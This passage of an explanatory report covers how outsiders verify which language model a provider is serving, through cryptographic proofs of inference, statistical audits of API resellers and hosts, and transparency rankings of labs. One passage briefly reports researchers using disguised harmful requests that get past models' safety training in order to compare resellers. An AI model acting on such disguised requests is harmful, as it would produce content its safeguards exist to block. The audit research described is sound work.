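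Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, and the amount of work FlashProve does depends mainly on that smaller number. FlashProve also loads the weights from ordinary memory a piece at a time, so one GPU is enough.

The figure of 110 tokens per second applies to a batch of 24 requests. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that such a batch takes 221 to 226 seconds, so a customer would wait almost four minutes for a proof. A request proved alone takes about a minute but uses more than six times as much GPU time as it would in a batch.

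### Why checking takes so little work

A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, called *matrices*. Someone can check a multiplication with much less work than it takes to do it. Suppose the provider says that A times B equals C:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and uses them to shrink each row of B and C to a single number:

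- C becomes 19 × 1 + 22 × 10 = 239 and 43 × 1 + 50 × 10 = 543.
- B becomes 5 × 1 + 6 × 10 = 65 and 7 × 1 + 8 × 10 = 87.
- Multiplying A by the shrunken B gives 1 × 65 + 2 × 87 = 239 and 3 × 65 + 4 × 87 = 543.

The two results agree. If the provider had put 51 in place of 50, the first line would have given 553 and the checker would have noticed. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the usual method of computing the product takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes 75 million. The provider must not know the random numbers in advance, or it could choose a wrong C that passes.

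A customer can't do this check directly, because it uses all the weights. FlashProve therefore also encodes the numbers so that a few samples are enough. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper about a competing system, identifies the encoding as a *Reed–Solomon code*, which treats a list of numbers as points on a curve and calculates many more points on it.

Two different straight lines cross at most once. Similarly, two different curves of the kind this code fits through 1,000 points agree in at most 999 places. If the provider extends a list of 1,000 numbers to 4,000 points, changing one of the original numbers changes at least 3,001 of those points. Each random sample then has at least a 75% chance of hitting a changed point, and the chance that 50 samples all miss is less than one in 10³⁰.

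The provider puts the points in a Merkle tree before it knows which ones it will have to open. It derives the random choices by hashing what it has already committed to, so it can produce the whole proof without any messages from the customer. It also mixes in random numbers to keep the weights secret.

This protection eventually runs out because every batch of proofs opens more points. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches per commitment, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch.

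The provider has to do all this encoding and hashing on top of the original calculation. The cryptographer Rothblum cites estimates that general-purpose proof systems take 10,000 to a million times as much work as the computation itself. FlashProve, which is designed for language models, takes roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary serving.

### The cost of a million proofs a day

Suppose a company wants to prove a million requests a day, each with 1,024 tokens:

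- **Chips:** A million requests contain 1.024 billion tokens. At 110 tokens per second, they take about 9.3 million seconds of GPU time. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the company needs about 108 H100s working nonstop.
- **Data:** The proofs take up about 19 terabytes a day.
- **Commitments:** The company needs a new commitment about every 16 days, even if the weights never change.

Without proofs, the same text would take the equivalent of one or two H100s. This comparison may overstate FlashProve's overhead. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the baseline is *prefill*, in which a server processes a finished text all at once. Writing a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time, so the ratio for a typical chat would be lower.

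Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, each proof costs about half a cent. A hospital might pay that for a summary of a patient's records, but a company with a free chatbot probably wouldn't.

The regular new commitments could also confuse customers. They presumably use fresh random numbers, so two commitments to the same weights would look different, and the provider would have to show separately that it hadn't changed the model.

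### Which tokens a proof covers

Descriptions of FlashProve differ on how much of a reply it proves. Constantin and Razzaq describe a proof that the committed weights produced the reply. Solberg describes a narrower proof that by default covers one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability after the text it has processed. Providers can also choose to check every token of a saved reply, but with a looser test that doesn't require each token to be the most probable.

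Solberg has a competing product, but his account is more specific. The looser test is reasonable because chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so a strict test of every token would reject many replies that did come from the committed model.

The strict test would require a separate proof for each token. At about nine seconds per proof, a 500-token reply would take an H100 more than an hour. The looser test needs only one proof but is easier to cheat. A dishonest provider could substitute a smaller model, and some of its replies might pass because it often picks words that are also plausible under the larger one.

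FlashProve also doesn't check that the provider picks tokens fairly. If someone asks for a hotel in Lisbon and the model gives two hotels about the same probability, the provider could always pick the one that pays it a commission. According to Solberg, the provider could also cut a reply short, and the shorter version would still pass. Someone who asked about a medicine might then miss a warning in the last sentence.

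A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, including the prompt. This is enough for a short question and answer, but not for a long document or most programming work.

### The model in the proof is not quite the usual one

A proof needs calculations with exactly one correct result. Rounding on ordinary chips can vary, so FlashProve uses a version of the model that works only with whole numbers. For more complicated functions, it looks up results in tables.

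This changes some of the model's choices. Solberg cites Anthropic's measurements on two sets of test text, where the most probable token differed from the usual 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If differences occurred at random and at the same rates in the model's own replies, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would be identical in both versions, even if both always picked the most probable token.

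Song's main objection is that providers don't run this whole-number version. An honest provider that serves the usual model might therefore be unable to prove a reply afterwards. Song adds that these failures could gradually reveal something about the model, because they depend on its private calculations.

The provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to everyone, possibly without losing much quality. Solberg made whole-number versions of two other models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and they scored within 1.6 points of the originals on the MMLU test. But he notes that Anthropic reported no such test for FlashProve. The FlashProve tests also started from weights that another group had already quantized to 4 bits.

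### What the Lean proofs guarantee

Claude helped build FlashProve. According to Constantin, Anthropic considered Claude's design choices hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs automatically. They cover three properties of the protocol:

- **Completeness:** An honest provider's proof passes.
- **Soundness:** A dishonest provider has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted.
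- **Zero knowledge:** The proof doesn't reveal the weights.

The team also wrote two programs for checking proofs, one in Lean and one in C++. Proofs in Lean guarantee that the Lean program accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem, but it is slow, so customers would normally use the C++ program. The two programs agreed on every proof the team tried, though the C++ program could still contain a mistake that the tests missed. A customer with a lot at stake could run both.

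The team may also have proved the wrong thing. FlashProve is described in a paper, in Lean and in the code that runs, and Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that all three match. Someone has to read the Lean theorems and decide whether they mean what customers want, and the team provides a visual tool to help.

The program that produces the proofs hasn't been verified in Lean. A mistake in it shouldn't make a customer accept a false claim, because the checking program would reject the proof. But it could expose the provider's weights, for example if the program used the same secret random numbers twice. A lab with an expensive model would want the program carefully audited before relying on it.

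### Attestable and Sable

Attestable, a startup, announced a system for the same purpose three months before FlashProve. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company raised $20 million and that it wrote that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible until it solved the problem. Its system can handle about 16,000 tokens and also uses whole numbers for the matrix multiplications. Attestable calls both limits temporary and labels its own speed figures, measured on one H100, as alpha results. Anthropic has published FlashProve's code, so anyone with suitable hardware can repeat FlashProve's measurements.

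Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai, also published the code for Sable. Sable covers the whole reply, including where the reply ends. It can also check the random choice of tokens, because the random seed is part of the claim the provider must prove.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
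| Tokens covered | One by default, or all with a looser test | All |
| Random choice of tokens | Not checked | Checked |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core | About 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as its own serving software takes to process it. Solberg estimates the cost for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents.

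A closed lab couldn't safely use Sable, because each proof leaks a little information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Sable is better suited to companies that host open-weight models, since their customers can calculate the commitment from their own copy of the weights.

### Checking only part of the work

Checks can take much less computation if customers accept a larger chance of error. Song's FlashProve-Next, which is independent of Anthropic, lets the provider use its ordinary serving software. The software records intermediate results, and the provider later proves only a random sample of the steps. A step passes if its result is within the normal range of rounding error.

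By default, the provider proves three groups of 105 samples. If half of the steps in a group are wrong, each sample has a 50% chance of missing them, so the chance that all 105 miss is one in 2¹⁰⁵. The chance has to be this small because the provider gets its samples by hashing its own records and could keep trying until it got a set that missed the wrong steps. Even after 2⁶⁴ tries, it would have only about a one in 2⁴¹ chance of success.

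The default settings give no guarantee against a provider that gets just under half of the steps wrong in every reply. Song argues that the usual ways to save money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect most or all of the steps. Lowering the limit on wrong steps from 50% to 10% would require 2,073 samples, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

So far, Song has tested the method mainly on small models. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds of GPU time in a less strict mode. The mathematical argument that this version keeps everything secret is unfinished.

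Other methods avoid these proofs. *TOPLOC* describes compact fingerprints of the numbers a model computes while it writes a reply. In its tests, the fingerprints revealed every change to the model, prompt or number format, without false alarms. But the checker needs the weights, so customers of a closed model couldn't use this method. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, argue that services with technology for keeping users' prompts private could also use it to check replies with little extra computation.

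An inspector could also demand full proofs for only some requests. Cankaya's plan for AI agreements between countries, in which inspectors pick committed records at random, includes this as a possible backup. In the example of a million requests a day, proving 1% would take about one H100 instead of 108. As with false training steps, checking 1% would almost certainly catch a provider that used the wrong model for 1,000 requests. If the provider did so for only 100 requests, the check would miss it about 37% of the time.

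This could work well for a regulator who wants to know whether a company often switches models, but it does little for a patient who wants to check one reply, because the inspector would probably not pick that reply.

### What this means for users of Claude

There is no sign that Anthropic uses FlashProve for Claude. The company tested it on Meta's model and called the work "intermediate progress". A system for Claude's users would have to handle much longer texts. Song also points out that closed services add hidden instructions and reasoning to a conversation, which a proof would have to account for without revealing.

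Users would also need to know which model the commitment represents. A provider could commit to a small model, advertise a large one and issue valid proofs for every reply. An outside evaluator could prevent this by asking for proofs during its safety tests and publishing the commitment that those proofs match. If the provider has to renew the commitment, the evaluator would have to confirm the new one.

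Even then, a proof wouldn't show what data the developer trained the model on, which would take a separate proof of training. It also wouldn't show that the model is safe or that its answer is correct. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) is part of research that found gaps between what such certificates prove and what users assume they prove.

A proof could still be useful when the answer is false. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, a proof that strictly covered the whole reply would show that the company's committed model could produce that reply. The company could then no longer dismiss the patient's screenshot as a forgery.

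## Audits of model APIs: checking identity from the outputs

Few services offer their customers hashes or proofs, so people who doubt which model they are using can usually check only its replies. Businesses and researchers mostly get those replies through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a model. Each request includes the model's name, and the service returns text.

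The doubts are greatest with unofficial resellers. Labs don't sell access everywhere. OpenAI's API, for example, is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran. Resellers offer the same models there and say that they pass requests on to the official service, but customers can't see whether they do. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these services. Individuals who don't clearly identify themselves run 15 of them, and four of the 17 have since shut down.

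Scientists use resellers too. Zhang and colleagues began with papers with published code from two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 papers that used language models through an API, 21 contained a reseller's address. Searching the code-sharing site GitHub for those addresses led the researchers to more papers and resellers. By December 6, 2025, they had a list of 187 papers, and peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of them.

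### What three resellers delivered

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, which makes 24 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model at one provider). They put the same questions to each endpoint and to the official API, with the same settings, three times over. Some of the gaps were enormous:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through each reseller.
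- On legal questions, the same model scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers.
- On competition mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through one of them.

Other endpoints did almost as well as the official APIs. One reseller averaged only 2.6 points below them on the mathematics and science tests. The researchers found no link between an endpoint's price and how much accuracy it lost.

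They also sent harmful requests, disguised in ways that can get past a model's safety training, and had another model rate how harmful the replies were. With one kind of disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. A safety researcher who tested Gemini through a reseller would have made it look safer than it is. With another disguise, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through one reseller, a difference that could be chance.

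To identify the models, the researchers used LLMmap, a tool that sends each model a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, the advertised model was the closest match, but the answers were less similar than usual. When the researchers tested LLMmap on endpoints they had set up, it flagged correctly labeled ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 correctly labeled endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain 11 mismatches.

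The 11 failures may not all be cases of a reseller serving a cheaper model. One endpoint that was supposed to serve GPT-5 mini looked like GPT-5, which is more expensive. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled a Chinese open-weight model with 9 billion weights, but its score in competition mathematics fell by only 2 to 8 points, and such a small model should have done far worse. LLMmap can only return models in its database, so its result may have been the nearest entry rather than the model that was running. The resellers may also have sent only some requests to the real GPT-5.

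An endpoint can also pass the identity check and still perform poorly. LLMmap recognized Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, even on the endpoints that failed the medical test badly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money.

The audit casts doubt on the 187 papers, but nobody can say which results are wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun any of the papers' experiments. They tested only three resellers, and by then some of the papers were more than a year old. Authors whose reseller has closed can no longer test it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that rerunning 30% of the papers, for example, would cost $115,000 to $140,000, mostly for people's time. They advise anyone who has to use a reseller to test it before and during a study, save the raw replies, and publish the exact address and dates of access.

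### When the developer tests the hosts

Problems like these also occur at established companies that host open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many firms sell access to them. Users who get poor answers from one of these firms may blame Kimi, so in 2025 Moonshot began testing other companies' hosting and publishing the results. It explained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that it wanted customers to be able to choose a host on more than price and speed.

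The first version of the test was about *tool calls*, in which a model asks another program to do something, such as look up a flight. The model has to write the request in an exact format, or the program will reject it. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes sending 4,000 requests to each host and measuring two things:

- **Valid calls:** how many of the host's tool calls were in the right format.
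- **Agreement:** whether the host's model called a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's own API. This score, known as F1, combines the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's API also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made.

These are some of the results for one Kimi K2 model on November 15, 2025:

| Host or software | Valid calls | Agreement with Moonshot's API |
|---|---|---|
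| Moonshot | 100% | About 84% when repeated |
| Fireworks | 100% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 84.5% | 50.6% |
| Together | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| vLLM (free software) | 76.0% | At least 80% |
| SGLang (free software) | 73.1% | At least 80% |

Repeated runs of Moonshot's own API gave matching results only about 84% of the time, because the model's word choice is partly random. Moonshot therefore accepted any host that scored above 80%.

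The last two rows are the best reason to suspect mistakes instead of fraud. vLLM and SGLang are programs for running models, so fraud is unlikely to explain why about a quarter of their tool calls were invalid. Four hosts, including Together, had almost the same share of invalid calls, which suggests that they were running the real model on standard software.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much can go wrong with the right weights. When its author first ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, the model produced only 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's API produced 1,286. The author found three faults:

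- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model its turn has begun, so the model carried on writing from where the user had stopped.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a different format, and a scrap of computer code ended up in the prompt.
- vLLM rejected some usable tool calls because their labels differed slightly from the official format.

After Moonshot corrected the template that turns a conversation into a prompt, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service has a component that prevents these calls, which vLLM lacked. A hash of the weights would have matched throughout, even when more than four-fifths of the expected tool calls were missing.

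Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its later Kimi K2.6 model. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the early complaints came from people using the wrong settings, such as the wrong temperature. The new version first checks that the host enforces the right ones. It then tests:

- reading text in images
- answering harder questions about images
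- competition mathematics, which requires very long answers
- tool calls
- complete programming tasks

The mathematics test checks for damage from quantization that shows up in long answers but not in short ones. Running all the tests takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot also lets hosts try new models before release and helps the vLLM and SGLang developers fix faults in their software.

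Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has an interest in making its own API look best. But it published the test program and half of the tool-call requests, so a host that disputes its score can repeat much of the test. Some hosts may still have quantized the model to save money without saying so, though whether a host was careless or dishonest matters little to a customer whose software keeps failing.

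### How to compare two sets of answers

Moonshot's tests measure how well a model works. To check whether a host is running a particular model, an auditor can compare the host's replies with those of a known genuine copy. Because replies vary from one try to the next, the auditor needs many of them and a way to tell whether a difference is too large to be chance.

Suppose an auditor asks both models for a random number, 50 times each. The genuine model returns "42" in 30 of its answers and the host's model in 15, a gap of 15. The auditor then mixes all 100 answers together, splits them at random into two groups of 50 and records the new gap. If the auditor repeats this 1,000 times, only about five of the shuffles will produce a gap of 15 or more, so such a gap would be rare if both sets of answers came from the same model.

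Auditors often flag a host when fewer than 5% of shuffles produce a gap as large as the observed one. At this threshold, an honest host fails about one test in 20. A test's *power* is the chance that it detects a real substitution.

Model equality testing, a method developed by Gao and colleagues, applies the same idea to whole replies. It counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, and then calculates:

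(average for pairs of host replies) + (average for pairs of genuine replies) − 2 × (average for mixed pairs)

If both sets came from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. The auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets to see how large the result can get by chance. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) notes that this method found 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models incompatible with Meta's original weights.

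### Why quantization is hard to detect

Quantizing a model makes it cheaper to run and leaves its behavior almost the same, so hosts have an obvious reason to do it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could detect the difference. They collected thousands of replies from four open-weight models and their 8-bit versions, then trained four kinds of text classifier to tell them apart.

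The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had used the same approach and reported about 98% accuracy in telling apart entirely different models, and about 80% for larger and smaller models of the same series. Different models have different patterns of phrasing, which a classifier can learn. Quantization does not change those patterns and mostly affects the output when two possible tokens are almost equally likely.

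Asking a model what it is isn't a reliable way to identify it. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models usually named their family and developer correctly, but not their size or whether they were quantized. An operator can also use the system prompt to make a model give another name. The probability of each token is much better evidence. Some APIs return it along with the text, but in March 2025 Anthropic's and several others did not.

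Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found a more sensitive method. The auditor does the following:

1. Send an ordinary prompt to the host and keep the single reply.
2. Run the same prompt 100 times on a genuine copy of the model.
3. Score all 101 replies by how unexpected their words are to the genuine model.
4. Note where the host's reply comes in the ranking.
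5. Repeat this with 100 different prompts.

If the host runs the genuine model, each reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so about 10 of the 100 replies should fall in each tenth. If 30 fall in the most unexpected tenth, the host is almost certainly running a different model or running the genuine one differently.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on hosts that used a quantized model for some share of their replies, from none to all. Averaged over all shares, the test caught 4-bit versions of three models 39% to 64% of the time and 8-bit versions 5% to 13%. An honest host would also fail about 5% of the time, so the test hardly worked on 8-bit versions.

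The rank-based test did avoid one false alarm. Model equality testing flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face every time because the host was leaving out the space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, the alarm rate fell to 21%, close to the rank-based test's 19%.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that detection depends heavily on the choice of prompt. A 4-bit version of a small Qwen model was detected in 42% of queries when the prompts allowed many different answers, but in 6% when they had few plausible answers, which is about the same as the false alarm rate.

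If thousands of replies aren't enough to tell two models apart, most users won't notice the difference. But customers who paid for the full version still didn't get it, and a small loss of precision may matter in very long answers, which Moonshot tests separately for that reason.

### Telling a substitute from an unusual setting

Bruckner's method needs very little text. He asked 165 models for one-word answers to simple requests, such as a random number, color or city, in four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53. Using all the questions, Bruckner could verify a model's identity with an error rate of 7.3%, and the whole study cost $34.44.

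Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In 10 of these pairs, the answers differed more than they did in the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. He doesn't accuse anyone of fraud, because an update, openly permitted quantization or stored replies could also cause such differences.

Legitimate differences in hosts' settings complicate every test of this kind. Hosts choose their own temperature, add their own system prompts and discourage the model from repeating itself, usually without telling anyone. An auditor can make a test tolerate these differences, but it may then miss a substituted model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted the two earlier tests to accept a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a host that sent 10% of them to a different model.

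Their own test, published in October 2026, relies on the fact that a change of settings makes all the replies slightly more or less surprising, whereas a host that sometimes uses another model produces a few replies that stand out. The auditor first finds the temperature at which the replies as a whole look normal for the genuine model, then counts those that are still extremely surprising. If there are more than a change of settings alone would produce, the auditor flags the host. For 200 replies, the limit was between five and eight.

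Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints they had reason to consider honest, and each was flagged in no more than 6.9% of audits. They then simulated hosts that replaced 10% of replies, testing several substitutes. In 13 of 16 such tests, 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution at least 69% of the time and cost less than 16 cents in API fees.

When replies were long, the test almost never detected one deployment of the previous version of the same model, even if the host used it for a quarter of all requests. When replies were short, it failed to flag hosts that had quantized the model to 4 bits. In 79% to 99% of audits, it flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt, so an alarm is a reason to ask the host questions but doesn't prove that it swapped the model.

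A dishonest provider can also try to recognize an audit and serve the advertised model only while it lasts. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary prompts, varying them and spreading them over time. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges. These offer little assurance, since a reseller can change the model the day after passing.

### Closed models have no reference copy

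Most of these tests need a genuine copy of the model. With a closed model, an auditor can compare a reseller's API with the lab's official one, as Zhang and colleagues did, but has nothing to compare the official API with. Even the official version can be ambiguous. Bruckner found that GPT-4 gave noticeably different answers through OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, an authorized channel.

A lab could help by giving a trusted auditor access before release. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each model a secret preference for certain words, which it would use only in the short summaries of its reasoning that some services show. The auditor could later look for those words without access to the company's servers. But the lab has to cooperate, and if one model writes the summary and another writes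 the answer, the test checks only the model that writes the summary.

Without such help, outsiders can check whether a closed model has changed since an earlier date. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a comparison between two sets of replies from the same API, one collected at the start and one later. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes two ways to choose the prompts. One is to search for prompts where the model gives two tokens nearly equal probability, because even a tiny change to the model can change which token it outputs. The auditor may have to search again after each change. The other is to use the same fixed prompts for every model and add up the evidence as new replies arrive.

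Either method can reveal a change, but not its cause. If a lab has served a different model from the one it tested from the first day of release, neither method will detect the difference, because the served model hasn't changed.

### Same name, different answers

Claude users noticed a change of this kind in August 2025, when some of its replies got worse. Anthropic's status page, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*, lists one fault that affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and became more common from August 29. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Opus 4 and 4.1 also had problems for 56.5 hours. The model names stayed the same throughout.

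Some users suspected that Anthropic had lowered Claude's quality to save money. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company blamed three infrastructure bugs and said it never lowers quality because of high demand. Anthropic serves Claude through its own API, Amazon and Google, on several kinds of chip. Two customers using the same model may therefore get replies from different hardware, and a fault may affect only one customer.

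Outsiders had good evidence that something was wrong, but they had to take Anthropic's word for the cause. A verified hash of the weights could have ruled out a secret switch to a smaller model, but it could not have confirmed the faults Anthropic described, which were in how it ran the models.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar problem in spring 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the company had made three unrelated changes to the product in March and April, including one to how much reasoning the model does. Each change affected different users at different times, so their complaints seemed inconsistent. Anthropic said that the changes had not affected the weights or the API. An auditor who tested Claude only through the API would have found nothing wrong, because the changes were in Claude Code itself.

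## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: what closed labs publish

Outsiders could tell that Claude had changed in August 2025, but they needed Anthropic to tell them why. For most facts about a closed model, they likewise depend on what the developer chooses to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much that is. (A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot.)

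The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average was about 41. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

### How a company earns points

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. They cover what went into a model (34 indicators), the model itself and its release (30), and how people use it (36). For example:

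- Does a third party have direct access to the training data?
- Does the company disclose how much computing power the final training run used?
- Does it disclose the quantization of the model it serves to customers?
- Does it disclose the default system prompt for at least one product or service?

For *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Stanford CRFM asked companies to write a report on their main model. Seven did, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers gathered public information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. AI agents helped with the search, and people reviewed everything the agents found. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score partly reflects how little effort a company put in.

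| Lab | Model scored | Who wrote the report | Result in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | The researchers | Middle group | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Google | Middle group | −6 |
| OpenAI | o3 | OpenAI | Middle group | −14 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Meta | Middle group | −29 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | The researchers | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |

The middle group, which also includes Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged 36. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except rewards for reporting flaws and the policy on keeping users' data, and it also disclosed information that OpenAI did not.

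Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), how people use their models and what effects the models have. They said more about safety and capability tests, but often too little for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which is the problem Liu and Sharma's certificates are meant to solve.

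### Why the average rose and fell

The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but the researchers changed their method both times.

The 2023 index covered only information that ten companies had already made public. The 2024 index kept the same indicators but invited companies to submit reports, which could include new information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covers 14 developers, which made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of the improvement over 2023 therefore came from what companies disclosed in these reports.

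In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several stricter so that only useful disclosures would earn points. A company could therefore lose points without withholding anything new. The researchers also added companies that turned out to score badly, such as xAI.

Some companies did become more secretive, though. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of them, even though it was one of the three highest-scoring companies that year. It's hard to say how much of Meta's 29-point drop was due to stricter scoring and how much to Meta disclosing less.

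### Credit for statements that nobody can check

A company can earn a point for a statement that outsiders cannot confirm. In 2024, for example, AI21 reported training compute of 6 × 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications). That figure may well have been right, but outsiders could not have told if it was wrong.

The index can also give little credit for things that people can check. Anyone can download Llama 4 and hash it, which is impossible with Claude, Gemini or o3, yet Meta scored lower than Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Releasing the weights directly earns only one point, which a company that withholds them can make up by publishing one more policy. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which all released the weights of their models in the index, scored 30 on average.

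Wan and colleagues designed the index to measure disclosure, and it does that reasonably well, but a high score doesn't show that what a company disclosed is true. The 2025 indicators partly address this problem. Three require a company to publish enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its tests of capabilities, risks and safety measures, and others concern access for outside evaluators. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that the tests companies report are of limited value to outsiders.

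Twenty of the 100 indicators are about training data, but the index covers the model a company is running in much less detail. Wan and colleagues ask whether a company discloses its version numbering system, a change log, the quantization and a system prompt. No indicator is about a hash of the weights, and a company could score 100 without giving customers any way to identify the model that answers them.

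### What the five labs published

The next table covers the same five models and what the labs' own documentation contained during 2025. The labs' newer models may differ.

| | OpenAI o3 | Anthropic Claude 4 | Google Gemini 2.5 | xAI Grok 3 | Meta Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Architecture | No | No | In outline | No | Yes |
| Training compute | No | No | No | Only relative to other models | Yes, in chip-hours |
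| Training data | Broad description | Broad description | Broad description | Broad description | Broad description and number of tokens |
| System prompt | No | Yes, for its apps | No | Yes, for its chatbot | Suggested prompt |
| Hash of the weights in use | No | No | No | No | Only for downloaded copies |

The novelist can learn little from the broad descriptions of training data. Anthropic's description for Claude 4 lists public web pages, data from other companies, from contractors and from consenting users, and synthetic data. Her books could be in any of the first three categories. Some laws, including California's training-data law, now require somewhat more disclosure. xAI has challenged the California law in court.

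The published system prompts are more specific, but users can't confirm that they are the ones in use. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after someone changed one without permission and Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. If this happened again, the prompt on xAI's public page could stay the same while the one on its servers changed. Users also can't confirm that the code X published for its feed is the code it runs.

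### Version names and system fingerprints

Labs give software developers some ways to notice a change. One is a dated name, such as o3-2025-04-16 or claude-sonnet-4-20250514. A general name may point to a newer model next month, but a dated one is supposed to refer to the same model for as long as the lab offers it. This promise covers only the model, so dated names didn't protect customers when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude worse in August 2025.

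OpenAI went further in November 2023, when it added a *system fingerprint* to replies from its API and let developers set the random seed. The fingerprint is a short code for the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings behind a reply. If a developer sends the same prompt with the same seed and gets a different answer and a different fingerprint, OpenAI has probably changed something on its servers.

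OpenAI assigns the fingerprint, and customers can't recalculate it as they could the hash of a file. It can change when the weights have not, and a customer can't tell which part of the system caused the change. It also stays the same if OpenAI changes the system without updating the fingerprint, whether by mistake or on purpose.

OpenAI's fingerprint is still useful for finding ordinary faults. A company whose software starts to fail can check whether the fingerprint changed that day. But this works only if OpenAI is honest and careful. The first step of Tang's proposal has the same limitation until someone obtains the weights.

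### Why labs keep the rest secret

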